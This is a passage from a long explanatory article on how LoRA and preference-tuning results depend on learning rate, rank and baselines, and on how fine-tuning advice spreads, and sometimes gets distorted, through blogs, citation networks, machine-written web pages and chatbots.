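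At the lowest learning rate, 0.000001, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and ordinary LoRA scored 52.82%, a lead of more than 11 points. At 0.0001, ordinary LoRA scored 75.51% and the best variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59%, a difference of one problem out of the 1,319 in the test set. LoRA-GA's large lead came at a learning rate where ordinary LoRA scored almost 23 points lower than it did at 0.0001.

LoRA-GA uses the full model's gradient to set its starting matrices, which makes its first gradients about 100 times as large as LoRA's. It can therefore learn at low learning rates where ordinary LoRA makes little progress. A developer using LoRA at a learning rate of 0.000001 would gain by switching to LoRA-GA, but raising LoRA's learning rate would help twice as much and takes only one edit.

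Other shared settings can also create or hide a gain. With the learning rate held at 0.00005, raising the batch size to 256 cut LoRA's score from 72.71% to 65.28%, because the model received fewer updates, while LoRA-GA held up well. A paper that used large batches would have made LoRA-GA look better. Dropout barely changed most methods' scores, but it cut LoRA-GA's from 72.02% to 51.33%, because the team had computed its starting matrices without dropout. A paper that copied a common recipe with dropout could have made LoRA-GA look useless.

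Because they used a single random seed, He and colleagues can't settle which of two nearly equal methods is better. They set alpha to twice the rank, while Lee and colleagues set it equal to the rank. The two teams still agree, which suggests that the main result doesn't depend on that choice.

### Where the variants still help

Some differences remained after tuning. On Gemma at rank 8, a variant called DoRA beat LoRA by 1.1 points in maths and 0.95 in code. PiSSA did worse than LoRA at ranks up to 32, by as much as 1.67 points in maths, but slightly better at 128 and 256. The largest gap between any two methods was 2.15 points, for code at rank 4. These results give developers some reason to try DoRA if memory or storage restricts them to a very low rank. A developer who reads only a result at rank 128 could choose the wrong variant.

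Lee and colleagues also point to LoRA-One, which they did not test. Its developers swept the learning rate thoroughly and still found an advantage of about two points on Llama. Other variants may better preserve what a model knew before fine-tuning, but accuracy on the new task does not measure this.

A variant can also be less sensitive to the choice of learning rate. On the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 at a learning rate of 0.0011, PiSSA still scored 27.8% in maths and 26.9% in code, while every other method fell to nearly zero on at least one of the two tasks. For someone who can do only one run, this may matter more than the best score a method can reach.

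The study covers text-generating models with up to 13 billion weights. Lee and colleagues kept the learning-rate schedule, the warm-up and the placement of the LoRA matrices fixed, and say that tuning these might change the results. Still, the two studies establish that a gain measured at one learning rate is poor evidence that a method is better.

### DoRA and the 37.2%

In their discussion of earlier work, Lee and colleagues write that DoRA brought "substantial gains of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning tasks". The number is correct, but they leave out the condition under which it was obtained.

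Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, split each weight matrix into a direction and a magnitude. LoRA's matrices change the direction, and a separate trained vector m sets the length of each column:

W′ = m · (W + BA)/‖W + BA‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of each column, so each column of the fraction has length 1. Liu and colleagues had observed that in full fine-tuning, large changes in direction came with small changes in magnitude, and vice versa, while in LoRA the two grew together. They designed DoRA so that direction and magnitude could change separately.

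Their main comparison used rank 32 and the same eight commonsense tasks.

| Model | LoRA | DoRA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 74.7% | 78.4% | 3.7 points |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 80.5% | 81.5% | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 77.6% | 79.7% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 80.8% | 85.2% | 4.4 |

The 37.2 figure comes from a later experiment that tested different ranks on the smallest of these models. At rank 8, DoRA scored 77.96% and LoRA 40.74%, a difference of 37.22 percentage points. LoRA was only about five points better than guessing, so its training had failed. At rank 4, both methods did badly, with DoRA at 61.89% and LoRA at 39.49%.

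A low rank doesn't usually make LoRA collapse like this. In *DoRAN* (2025), LoRA scored 74.09% and DoRA 74.94% on the same model and tasks with 0.25% of the weights trained. Rank 8 in Liu and colleagues' setup would train a similar share, about 0.21%. In *ScaLoRA* (2025), LoRA averaged 76.83% at rank 8 on one of two newer Llama models. The most likely cause is an unsuitable learning rate or alpha, but this is hard to confirm because the table of settings in the DoRA paper covers only ranks 16 and 32.

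In the next sentence, Lee and colleagues write that another variant, LoFT, gained a further 40.0% over DoRA "in the same evaluation setting". If both figures are percentage points, adding them to LoRA's 40.74% gives an impossible accuracy of 118%. The 40.0% probably has a similar origin. *LoFT* (2025) compares the methods at ranks 4, 2 and 1, where DoRA sometimes fails too. At rank 2, DoRA scored 9.7% on WinoGrande, a two-choice task on which guessing would score about 50%.

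The more modest 3.7 points also depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues tuned DoRA's learning rate for each model. They took LoRA's scores for the two LLaMA models from an earlier paper and reused that paper's LoRA settings for the newer models. They say they adjusted only the learning rate to ensure a fair comparison. *Dual LoRA* (2025) likewise tunes its own method's learning rate and keeps every other setting from an earlier paper "in order to make a fair comparison". *Dual Decomposition of Weights and Singular Value Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) instead uses the same learning rate for every method to make the comparison fair. Tuning only the new method's rate favours that method, while a shared rate can favour either. Giving each method the same number of attempts to find its own best rate avoids both problems.

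Later comparisons at ordinary ranks mostly show little difference between LoRA and DoRA. In *BeamLoRA* (2025), LoRA scored 83.7% and DoRA 83.2% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In *ChainDoRA* (2026), LoRA scored 69.88% and DoRA 69.39% with identical settings at rank 32 and about 15,000 examples, though the researchers warn against treating this as a general verdict. DoRA led by 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues trained a model on images and text with settings that others had chosen for LoRA. A small advantage for DoRA, mostly at low ranks, fits this evidence better than an advantage of 37.2 or no advantage at all.

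Developers are more likely to see these numbers in a company's blog than in a paper. NVIDIA's *Introducing DoRA, a High-Performing Alternative to LoRA for Fine-Tuning* lists the gains on the Llama models without the rank or the learning rates. For Llama 2, its table lists DoRA at 80.5% with 0.84% of the weights trained. In the research paper, the version that trained 0.84% scored 79.7%, and the 80.5% came from a version with half the rank, which trained 0.43%. The mistake is small, but NVIDIA's own researchers developed DoRA, so even the organisation that produced a number can misreport the conditions behind it.

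### Which preference losses differ after tuning

Tuning doesn't always make every method perform equally well. DPO soon had many rivals with different loss formulas. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared eight of these losses, including DPO's.

Preference-tuning losses can be pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the gap between the scores of the better and worse answers. A pointwise loss raises the better answer's score and lowers the worse answer's score separately, however wide the gap already is.

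Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, normally have no beta and learn from example answers and preferences in a single stage. To compare them with the others, the team gave both a beta and a separate first stage of ordinary fine-tuning. For each method, they then tried every combination of at least six betas and four learning rates, and repeated the search for different models and tasks.

Tuning the beta added to ASFT raised its win rate on a task of summarising Reddit posts by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. This reduced DPO's lead from about 47 points to 4.

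This table gives the win rates after tuning. The first task compares a 3-billion-parameter Llama's summaries with reference summaries. The second, ArenaHard, compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama's answers to difficult requests with a reference model's answers. Other language models judged the comparisons.

| Loss | Type | Reddit summaries | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
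| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

The first seven methods in the table are too close to rank on the summaries. The test had 500 examples, so a win rate near 91% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. On ArenaHard, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so a random ranking would produce this result about 1.4% of the time. The same division appeared with another model, Mistral 7B, on all three measures the team used. The margins of error within the pairwise group are about two points and overlap, so the table doesn't show that SimPO is better than DPO.

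The team also compared two ways that losses score an answer. Some losses compare the answer's probability with a reference model's, and others use its odds, which are the probability that the model gives that answer divided by the probability that it doesn't. The choice between them made no consistent difference.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity by shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt together, without improving their order. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither type of loss works well. This would explain why the gap appeared with the larger models on general requests but not on the summaries, but it is still a hypothesis. The study covers only preference data collected in advance, not methods that gather new comparisons during training.

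The comparison is weaker evidence about ORPO as its inventors published it. In an earlier test on the eight-billion-weight Llama, single-stage ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark judged by a language model. Moving the ordinary fine-tuning into its own stage raised this to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Someone who chooses ORPO to avoid the extra stage should expect a result closer to 14.8%.

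### Ten thousand times fewer weights, three times less memory

Efficiency claims also have baselines, and the best-known claims about LoRA come from a single very large model, GPT-3. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut the number of trainable weights 10,000-fold and memory use to a third, compared with full fine-tuning.

The figure of 10,000 is easy to reconstruct. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. With rank-4 matrices beside two of the weight matrices in each layer, LoRA trains

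96 × 2 × 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) ≈ 18.9 million weights,

about 9,300 times fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. For a single square matrix of width d, the reduction is d²/(2dr), or d/(2r), so it shrinks when the model is narrower or the rank is higher. With rank 16 on all the main matrices of a common seven-billion-weight design, LoRA trains about 40 million weights, a reduction of roughly 170 times instead of the 10,000 in Diehl's tutorial.

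The effect on memory is much smaller, because a frozen weight still takes up space. In one common arrangement, full fine-tuning with Adam needs about 16 bytes for every weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and Adam's two running averages. LoRA needs only two bytes for each frozen weight. For a model with seven billion weights, full fine-tuning therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, while LoRA needs about 14, plus less than one gigabyte for its own matrices.

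Full fine-tuning and LoRA must both also store activations, the intermediate results needed to calculate gradients. Activations take up more memory as the batch size and text length increase, and freezing the weights removes few of them. If activations take 10 gigabytes, LoRA reduces total memory about fivefold, from 122 gigabytes to 24. If they take 60 gigabytes, the total falls only from 172 to 74, a factor of 2.3.

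Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The 350 gigabytes is exactly two bytes for each of the model's 175 billion weights. The 1.2 terabytes is about seven bytes per weight instead of 16, so their full fine-tuning already used fairly little memory. The threefold saving therefore depended on the baseline's storage as well as on LoRA, and a developer with a different setup could save more or less.

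### Four-bit training and total memory

The claim that 4-bit training needs a quarter of the memory starts from a correct calculation. QLoRA, a 2023 method, stores each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and trains ordinary LoRA matrices on top. For a model with 70 billion weights, this reduces the memory needed to store them from 140 gigabytes to 35.

The rest of the memory doesn't shrink with them. In this example, LoRA has rank 16 on all the main matrices, and the activations take an assumed 20 gigabytes.

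| Gigabytes | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 140 | 35 |
| Scaling factors for the 4-bit values | 0 | 4 |
| LoRA matrices, gradients and optimizer | 3 | 3 |
| Activations | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 163 | 62 |

The total falls by a factor of 2.6, but would fall by a factor of two with 60 gigabytes of activations. QLoRA can compress the scaling factors to about one gigabyte, which changes the ratio only slightly. The factor of four is relative to 16-bit LoRA, and the saving is much larger relative to full fine-tuning.

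Smaller models save less memory with 4-bit storage. He and colleagues measured peak memory use of about 30 gigabytes for ordinary LoRA on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, training on one 1,024-token example at a time. The weights account for about 16 gigabytes of that. If 4-bit storage cut the weights to 4 gigabytes and added no other memory use, the total would fall to about 18 gigabytes, a reduction by a factor of 1.7.

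NVIDIA's post on DoRA makes a similar efficiency claim, calling it a "costless replacement for LoRA" because developers can merge its parts into the original weights after training, so the finished model runs no slower. This is true of running the model, but in He and colleagues' test DoRA needed about 53 gigabytes of memory during training, 75% more than LoRA. Activation checkpointing, which recomputes some intermediate results instead of storing them, can reduce the difference but takes more computing time. Without it, a developer with a 48-gigabyte graphics card could have run the LoRA job but not the DoRA one.

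## How blogs, videos and language models repeat technical advice

NVIDIA's blog post on DoRA paired the score of one version with the share of weights trained in another. Anyone who copies those numbers from the post repeats the mistake, and most developers get their numbers second- or third-hand. Their sources differ in how far a reader can trace a number back and in what happens after someone finds an error.

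| Carrier | Sources | Date | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Usually cited, with settings in an appendix | On the first page | Public, but slow to reach people who cited the paper |
| Documentation | Uneven | Often only a version number | Reach every later reader, usually without a trace of the old advice |
| Blog post | Up to the writer | Usually visible | Up to the writer; copies elsewhere stay as they were |
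| Video | In the description, if anywhere | Upload date | Hard to make without a new upload |
| Chatbot answer | Links if the chatbot searched the web, often none otherwise | That of the answer, not of the advice | The user can object, but the next user won't see it |

Papers are the best at showing where their advice comes from. For example, Lee and colleagues' appendices include their practical heuristics for tuning LoRA, the ranges they searched and the scores they got, so a reader can look up the runs behind the advice.

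Corrections to papers travel less well. In December 2012 *Nature* published a paper linking a protein to cell death. Other groups could not reproduce the findings, and a retraction followed in February 2014. According to *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, the US National Institutes of Health had meanwhile offered an invention based on the paper for licensing, and apparently never withdrew the notice. In September 2015 a senior author's website still listed the paper without mentioning the retraction. (Two later papers suggest that the original result may have been right after all.)

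When documentation is corrected, the new advice replaces the old, and readers can't see that it changed. Unsloth's guide reversed its advice on learning rates and overfitting, but only an older copy showed this. When people repeat advice from blogs, they tend to leave out the cautions that came with it. Raschka's readers could ask in the comments why one run had broken the alpha rule, but LamaLab's handbook repeats the rule without mentioning that run, so its readers don't learn of the exception.

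### Ten reports, or one report ten times

A developer who finds the same setting in ten tutorials will trust it more than a setting found in one. Whether the extra trust is reasonable depends on how the ten writers got the setting.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after a report are the odds before it, multiplied by how likely the report would be if the claim were true and divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the odds start at 1 to 10 and each report is twice as likely if the claim is true, ten independent reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This brings them to about 102 to 1, a probability of 99%.

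Suppose nine of the ten writers copied the first. They would have copied a false claim as readily as a true one, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. Together, the ten reports only double the odds, from 1:10 to 1:5, which is a probability of 17%. The ten tutorials look the same to a reader whether or not their writers copied.

Real cases usually fall somewhere between, since many writers run their code before they publish it. These runs provide little evidence about which value is best when a wide range of values works tolerably. Suppose a writer would publish α = 2r 90% of the time if it were the best value and 80% of the time if it were merely adequate. Each such writer multiplies the odds that it is the best value, rather than merely adequate, by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and ten multiply them by only about 3.2. Together they provide good evidence that the setting works adequately, but very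 little about whether another value would do better.

### Greenberg's citation network

Showing sources doesn't solve this by itself. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collected every statement of one medical belief in the English-language papers that the PubMed database indexes. Many researchers believed that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced by muscle fibres, and injures them, in a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed the belief and 675 citations between them.

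Four of the most authoritative papers contained experimental data supporting the belief. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the belief. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four, so rivalry between groups doesn't explain the imbalance.

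Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C. Paths can therefore multiply much faster than citations. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view ended with 21 citations and 28 paths. Four review papers by one research group, which contained no new data, lay on 95% of all paths.

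Some papers also misrepresented the work they cited. One study found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and found either protein in only a few fibres of the other two. Three papers cited it as confirmation, and within ten years these citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths. Another paper cited a suggestion that deposits "may represent early changes" as an established fact.

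The network covers only one claim and doesn't show that the claim is false. To test whether the neglect of critical papers mattered, Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical data then available. In the simulation, five of the six critical papers became authorities.

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, used the same approach on the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Their study is a closer match for a borrowed learning rate because it traces specific numbers. Across 3,693 documents, about 1.5% of those cited in support contained original data. About 80% of citation paths for the first number, and 60% for the second, ended in a document that gave no data or source for the number or did not contain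 it.

Ranges sometimes became single numbers as documents repeated them. One document gave "40–45%", and a later one cited it for 40%. But while a hedged claim became a flat one in about 9% of paths, the opposite happened in about 8%.

When Puy and colleagues recalculated both shares from available data and models, they got 18–50% for wheat and maize and 45–90% for water. Both familiar numbers fall within those ranges, although 80% of the simulations for grain came out below 40%. The numbers were plausible, but poor citation had made people far too confident in them. Roughly the same is true of the α = 2r rule. A similar citation network would be hard to draw for fine-tuning advice because so many blog posts cite nothing.

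### Matching dropout to outliers

Sometimes there is no plausible reason why a number, or the rule that produces it, would work. In January 2025, for example, Karyna Naminas published a guide to fine-tuning settings on the trade site AI News (2025). It gives no source for its rule of thumb that developers should "match the dropout rate to the chance of outliers".

Dropout sets a random share p of the values to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average the same. LoRA software usually applies it to the values entering the matrix A. With 4,096 values and p = 0.05, about 205 become zero for each token, and the rest grow by about 5%. The selection doesn't depend on the example, so dropout doesn't filter out strange or mislabeled answers.

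Dropout discourages memorising by adding noise. How much noise is useful depends on how easily the model could memorise the data, which depends on the number of trainable weights, examples and epochs. If a developer trains for ten epochs on 200 clean examples, the rule gives a dropout of zero because there are no outliers, even though this is where memorising is most likely. For a single epoch on a million examples, a tenth of them outliers, the rule gives 0.1, though the model never sees the same example twice.

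Memorising wrong labels is harmful, so a noisier dataset may well benefit from more dropout. At most, that would support using more dropout when there is more noise, not setting the two percentages equal. Naminas correctly describes dropout's purpose in the same passage, and later tells readers to watch performance on validation data. A reader who did so would probably find that the outlier rule didn't help.

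An odd rule is no evidence that a language model wrote the article. People have always been able to invent rules of thumb.

### Nine sentences and a word list

A question-and-answer dataset about fine-tuning on Hugging Face is extremely repetitive. Dozens of its answers have exactly three sentences, and each sentence follows one of three patterns with a technical term inserted. The patterns can be combined in 27 ways, so about 20 terms, including "quantization", "early stopping" and "checkpoint management", are enough to produce about 540 answers.

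The answers don't depend on the question. One question is about problems caused by incorrect checkpoint settings, and the advice in the reply is "managing checkpoint management carefully". Another reply contains the false claim that checkpoint management directly influences gradient updates. Saving a copy of a model doesn't change how it trains. Many replies end with the advice to start small, observe the validation loss and adjust incrementally. This is sensible enough, but it doesn't include a starting value, and repeating it adds no information.

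The template is good evidence that a program assembled these answers, but not that the program was a language model, because a few lines of ordinary code and a word list could produce them. The dataset has instruction, input and output columns, a common format for fine-tuning, so someone may well train a model on it.

### Machine-written tutorials, videos and drafts

No known study counts machine-written fine-tuning tutorials, so the available evidence comes from related subjects. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) lists earlier measurements of machine-written text in research papers, peer reviews, online courses, news and discussion sites, but none in fine-tuning tutorials.

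Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries, each the title of a random wikiHow article, and examined 18,169 of the sites in the results. They classified 13.6% of these sites as mostly machine-written prose. For nearly two-thirds of the queries, at least one such site appeared in the top 20 results. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as the others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. However, wikiHow's articles are mostly about everyday tasks, so the share for questions about LoRA could be much higher or lower.

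The best figure for videos comes from medical education. In *AI-Generated "Slop" in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*, Jones, Newman and colleagues (2025) searched YouTube and TikTok early in 2025 for ten topics that first-year medical students find hard, such as the urea cycle. One researcher watched at least 30 seconds of each of 1,082 videos and flagged any with signs of AI, and three reviewers then watched the flagged ones in full. They judged 57 videos, or 5.3%, to be probably AI-generated and low-quality. Those videos attracted views, likes and comments at about the same rate as the rest, though a sample of 57 could have been too small to reveal a modest difference.

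The count could be too high or too low. Someone looking for telltale signs of AI will miss a well-made AI video and may flag a crudely made human one. The study is also nearly two years old, and Jones and colleagues noted that free tools could not yet generate long videos. They define slop by whether anyone took care over the material, so a careless video counts even if every statement in it is true.

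Technical blogs are closer to the subject, but the evidence about them is weaker. Write That Blog's *Why developers use LLMs to write blog posts* reports the results of an anonymous survey that the newsletter shared on social media and 181 people answered. Of those who had published posts drafted by a language model, 73% had not disclosed it. Among people who always used a model for drafts, 40% had never written a blog post before. But 72% of those who generated drafts edited them substantially, and 23% rewrote them completely. People who chose to answer the survey may be more careful than those who ignored it.

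A second survey suggests why so few writers disclose that they used a language model. In Write That Blog's *Wow, looks like Claude just wrote another blog post*, 78% of 668 respondents said they leave at once when a technical blog seems AI-written, and 71% said they avoid the author afterwards. The respondents were again volunteers, probably ones already annoyed by AI writing. Still, a writer who expects that reaction has a reason not to mention the model, and readers then lose a clue about where a number came from.

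Expert review may catch less than it used to. Andrew, who works on a team that edits documentation for Google's Chrome browser, described the change in *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship* (February 2026). Experts' drafts often used to need work on the writing, but the editors could generally trust the technical content. Now more drafts are well written but technically wrong. Sometimes an AI tool has changed code or meaning while improving the prose, and the expert hasn't noticed. In other cases, an employer has asked someone to cover more subjects, and the writer has relied on AI for the research.

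Andrew gives no counts, and this is one editor's experience. But the mechanism would apply particularly well to numbers, because a sentence would read just as smoothly if a polishing tool changed a learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.002.

### What detectors miss

Most large counts of machine-written text rely on detectors, programs that estimate from patterns in a text whether a language model wrote it. Even a small error rate can make a large share of a detector's flags wrong. He and Govindan give the example of a web where 5% of sites are mostly machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if the detector catches every machine-written site, it flags 5 sites correctly and about 0.95 wrongly in every 100, so roughly one in six of its flags is false.

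Detectors can also become less accurate as AI tools change. The method used by He and Govindan, which relies on an open detector called Binoculars, missed only about 2% of the sites they had built in 2025 with the website company Wix's AI tool. In September 2026 they built 67 more with Wix's new version, and the method identified none of them. With a commercial detector, Pangram, it identified all 67. But classifying 100,000 sites with Pangram would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars, so they kept the cheaper detector and treated their results as lower bounds.

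Two careful studies of AI writing on the web reached very different estimates. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated 33% for English-language pages a month later. Both teams sampled the web archive Common Crawl and used an open version of the detector Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that Pangram flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and corrected for missed pages and false alarms. Those choices probably explain much of the gap, but it is unclear how much each contributes.

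A detector of machine-written text cannot show whether the text is correct. A page written by a language model may give a learning rate from a careful sweep, and people wrote the faulty citations for the cone of uncertainty without help from machines.

### How half of new articles became most of the internet

The best-known number about machine-written text is now repeated without its conditions. It comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by Graphite, a company that helps websites attract readers through search. The study covers 55,400 English-language pages from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite kept only pages of at least 100 words that its software classed as articles or lists. About half of those published since early 2025 were mainly machine-written.

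TechRadar covered an earlier version of the study, from October 2025, under the headline *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, though the summary beneath it correctly referred to newly published articles. eWeek's title, *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*, also extended the finding from new articles to the whole internet. Almost a year later, UTS (2026), an Australian university's website, described the sample as news articles and reported that the AI-written share had fallen to 50%. Graphite attributes the lower figure to its switch from one detector to the average of three, which lowered its estimates by a mean of 3.3 points.

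In *Misleading claims that most web content is now AI-generated are spreading*, The Decoder objected to social media posts making this claim, and asked who is responsible for AI-generated text and why they publish it. The Decoder deliberately didn't link to the study, apparently Graphite's, because it looked like marketing. That suspicion is understandable, but the link would have been the quickest way for readers to find out that the number was about new articles.

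Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages on the whole web, including old pages and all languages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has lately been rising by about 8 points a year, but it is far below the 90% by 2026 that Europol estimated in 2022, as reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Graphite tested the detectors behind its figure on articles that models had written from a summary, with no human editing, and the detectors missed less than 2% of them on average. It did not test AI drafts that a person had then revised, which is how most of the technical bloggers in Write That Blog's survey worked.

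### Chatbots as advisers

Unlike a tutorial, a chatbot can ask about the model, the data and the available memory before it suggests a setting, so it might give better advice than the average blog post. There is no known 2026 test of ordinary chatbot answers about fine-tuning, so there is little evidence either way.

The nearest recent work, *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to guide a search for better LoRA settings. The researchers gave the model a written account of what the settings do and how they affect one another. The model converted each combination of settings into a list of numbers, and a search program used those lists and the results so far to choose the next combination to try. To save time, the researchers ran the trials on part of the data. After about 30 trials, out of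 some 45,000 possible combinations, they had settings that performed more than 20% better than standard ones.

That result is evidence for the whole procedure, including the expert knowledge in the prompt and the 30 training runs. It doesn't show what the model would have recommended to a developer who simply asked it for advice. (In *LLMZero* (2026), agents that run training themselves also got a written guide to the settings.) The 20% figure also depends on which settings counted as standard.

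In an older experiment, reported in *Optuna vs Code Llama*, Kochnev, Goodarzi and colleagues (2025) asked Code Llama, an open model for writing programs, to suggest without aid a learning rate, a batch size and a momentum for training other neural networks, mostly image classifiers. Only 1,006 of its 2,980 responses were relevant. It often suggested a batch size of 0, which makes training impossible. Its most common learning rate was 0.01, a familiar starting point for image classifiers but 200 times the default in Transformers, a library many people use to fine-tune language models.

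Current models are so much more capable that these failure rates are only of historical interest. But a fluent adviser could still make the mistake illustrated by the answer of 0.01, which is to give a commonly used value when the user needs one for a particular case.

Asking several chatbots the same question is a weaker check than it appears. If they all learned from the same tutorials, their agreement adds little independent evidence, and asking one chatbot ten times mainly measures how consistent it is. A link in the answer helps only if the user opens it. In the irrigation study, 30 to 40% of citation paths ended at a document that did not contain the number, which a reader could have discovered in each case with a minute's reading.

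### A possible loop

These sources could form a loop in which a language model learns a number from web pages, people publish the model's answers, and the next model learns the number from those pages. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Web pages repeat a number without its conditions | Direct, as with the alpha rule |
| Developers train language models on web text | Well established; Common Crawl is a main source, as Visokay and colleagues note |
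| The model learns the number and gives it as advice | No current test found for fine-tuning settings |
| People publish text that models wrote | Strong for the web in general, not measured for fine-tuning tutorials |
| Machine-written pages reach later models and chatbots | Partial |

Visokay and colleagues show that machine-written pages are in the archive from which developers build training sets, though developers filter that archive heavily and many of those pages may not survive. Machine-written text can also reach a chatbot's answers without training, since many chatbots search the web while they answer. eWeek reports a companion study by Graphite in which 18% of the articles that assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity drew on were AI-generated. This is well below the share among new articles, so web search by chatbots seems to favour human writing for now.

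Whether the loop would distort a number depends on how the model chooses its answer. Suppose 60 of 100 web pages recommend an alpha of twice the rank and 40 recommend an alpha equal to the rank. A model that always gives the most common answer will recommend twice the rank every time. If people publish 100 new pages from its answers, the rule will appear on 160 of 200 pages, or 80%. Another 100 such pages would bring the share to 87%, without any new experiments. A model that gave each answer as often as its sources do would keep the share near 60%. One that gave more weight to pages with experiments might spread a correction faster than a blogger could.

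Nobody appears to have traced a single fine-tuning number through the whole loop. Kochnev and colleagues built a small loop like the one above, except that they tested each suggestion before adding it to the data. They fine-tuned Code Llama on 3,700 records of settings and the accuracy each had produced, then asked it for new settings. They trained a network with each suggestion and added the settings and the measured accuracy to the data for the next round, which brought the total to 7,107 records. The best suggestions were about as good as those of Optuna, an ordinary search program. Because each result was measured, even a bad suggestion added useful information to the dataset.

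## How the numbers enter training runs and affect safety

Evidence of how numbers from tutorials enter real training runs is patchy, because people publish finished models far more often than they explain their settings. The best records now come from runs that AI agents set up by themselves.

### What people train with

*Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022) reports on interviews with people who train machine-learning models, followed by an online questionnaire. Thirty-one people completed the questionnaire and another 40 answered part of it. The study is about why people prefer one way of searching for settings to another, so it is little evidence about those who skip the search and copy a value.

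Configuration files are a more reliable record of training settings than people's memories. For *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues collected 49,982 of these files from Hugging Face's public site. Each file belonged to an adapter, the small set of trained weights that LoRA and similar methods produce. LoRA accounted for 48,007 of them, or 96%. The most common values were 4 for rank, 16 for alpha and 0.1 for dropout.

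These values look like a rule of α = 4r, but the researchers describe counting each value separately, so the most common rank and the most common alpha need not occur together. Suppose 40 of 100 files pair rank 4 with alpha 8, 30 pair rank 8 with alpha 16, and 30 pair rank 16 with alpha 16. The most common rank is 4 and the most common alpha is 16, yet no file contains both. The count also covers uploads, not people, so someone who publishes 500 adapters counts 500 times. And the files leave out the learning rate, the setting that matters most in many LoRA experiments, because a program doesn't need it to run a finished adapter.

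In *Stay Tuned*, Halfon, Gretz and colleagues at IBM (2024) measured how much worse models can perform with settings taken from public sources, which they call common practice, than with settings found by search. They tested the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 and the seven-billion-weight Mistral, both now old. In more than 10,000 training runs on 15 datasets, they tried 96 to 288 combinations of settings for each dataset, model and method.

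To choose one combination to recommend, they counted how often each one scored within 3% of the best result for a dataset. They then tested the combination that did so most often on a dataset they had left out of the count, since a developer with new data would be in the same position. This table gives the average scores for classifying texts after training on 1,000 examples. "Full search" means picking the best combination separately for each dataset.

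| Model and method | Borrowed settings | IBM's recommendation | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, all weights | 72.11 | 80.52 | 81.48 |
| Mistral, all weights | 14.73 | 65.89 | 78.14 |
| Llama 3, LoRA | 79.70 | 79.85 | 81.84 |
| Mistral, LoRA | 54.58 | 71.46 | 79.54 |

The loss from using borrowed settings was almost zero in one row and more than 50 points in another. For LoRA, the team used recipes that Llama's and Mistral's developers had published. They found no published advice for full fine-tuning, so they used Hugging Face's defaults, including the familiar learning rate of 0.00005. Their own top recommendation was a fifth of that rate for Llama and a tenth for Mistral.

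The low Mistral score doesn't quite reflect the library's defaults, though, because the team trained for ten epochs instead of the default three to give the borrowed settings a better chance. If the learning rate was already too high, the seven extra epochs may have done more damage.

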